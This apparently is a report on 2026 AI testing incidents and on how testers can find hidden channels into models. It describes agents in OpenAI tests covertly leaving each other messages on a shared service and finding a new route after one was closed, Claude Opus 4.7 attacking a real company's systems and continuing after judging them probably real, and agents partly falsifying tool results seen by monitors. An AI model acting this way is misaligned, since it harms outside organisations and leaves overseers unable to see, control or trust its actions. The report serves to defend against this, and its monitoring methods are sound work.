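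Agents also found a new channel after a known one was closed. OpenAI traces the first notes between agents to training runs in May, when the agents wrote them using access they had been given, without exploiting any weakness. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after a failure, and added restrictions. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to leave messages.

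Some people at OpenAI therefore knew about the channel before the attack, but this did not lead anyone to revise the assumption that the agents were isolated. The company acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not realise the board existed or how much it mattered.

### A test network that was connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude models could have gained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. All three involved a test environment run by Irregular, a company that does security testing for Anthropic.

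In the tests, each model had to find a piece of secret data on a simulated network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the machines were connected, so the agents could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the machines were connected until the review.

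In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated company and attacked the real one. In two of those runs, it wrongly concluded that the testers had included the real company on purpose.

The mistaken boundary also makes the results harder to interpret. The testers had asked for an attack on a simulated company, so a model that believed the prompt could cause real harm while trying to follow its instructions. This does not excuse all of the behaviour, because Anthropic says that in this incident, though not in the other two, the model continued after deciding that it was probably in a real environment.

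Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the earliest cases dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for some time when Anthropic began reading the transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day.

A small random sample would probably have missed them. The first incident involved four runs, so the three together involved at least six. If there were exactly six among the 141,006, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 runs would include at least one is

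1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. Testers therefore need a way to search all their records for signs of an unexpected connection.

### Establishing the boundary by observation

Any input that testers have seen reach the model is in R, so observation can add channels to a list, but it can't show that the list is complete. If technical restrictions hold, only inputs they permit can reach the model, but the July incident shows that they may not hold. Testers can use observation to find where the restrictions have failed.

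The most direct way to find a channel missing from the list is to log every piece of text that enters the model's input, along with its source, and check the sources against the list. The agents must not be able to alter these logs. METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained tool results that the agents had partly falsified. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different runs or logs.

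The amount of material is also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR's researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR acknowledges that it might not have detected deliberate deception in the agents' analysis.

Network records let testers check what an agent did without relying on its own account. In Anthropic's case, a single connection to an outside address would have shown that the environment was not sealed. But such records are less informative when agents misuse a service they are allowed to contact, as they did at OpenAI, so testers then have to check what the service is being used for. METR examined other entries in the part of the service that held the message board, and its initial impression was that fewer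 than 5% came from ordinary use.

Testers can also look for channels before agents find them. They could put a different nonsense word in each place that one agent can write to, then search the other agents' inputs for those words. Any match would reveal a route between two agents. OpenAI plans broader checks, with traps that raise an alarm when an agent touches them and automated probes that regularly test the restrictions.

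Testers should review an agent again whenever it gets a new tool, checking who can write the text that the tool returns and who can read what the agent writes through it. The second check is easy to forget when a tool seems to be only a source of information. Testers should also repeat the review when the model changes or gets more time to work, even if its tools stay the same.

The tasks used in these checks matter too. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of all 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Testers who used easy tasks and short time limits might have found no unexpected channel, however many times they repeated the trial.

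Finally, someone has to act on what the checks find. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI got this estimate by applying the monitor to an incident it already understood, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a different kind of channel.

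### What remains unknown

METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier training runs or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR also found that agents had exchanged some messages elsewhere, which its main data did not include, and that most transcripts lacked part of the agent's activity. METR believes the missing share is small, but had to estimate it from the records it had.

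It is also unclear how often agents create such channels. METR notes that similar message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents but gives no rate. The rate can't be estimated from the 2026 competition either, because its attackers were people who wrote into a single source and had one turn, while the agents at OpenAI influenced each other over several days.
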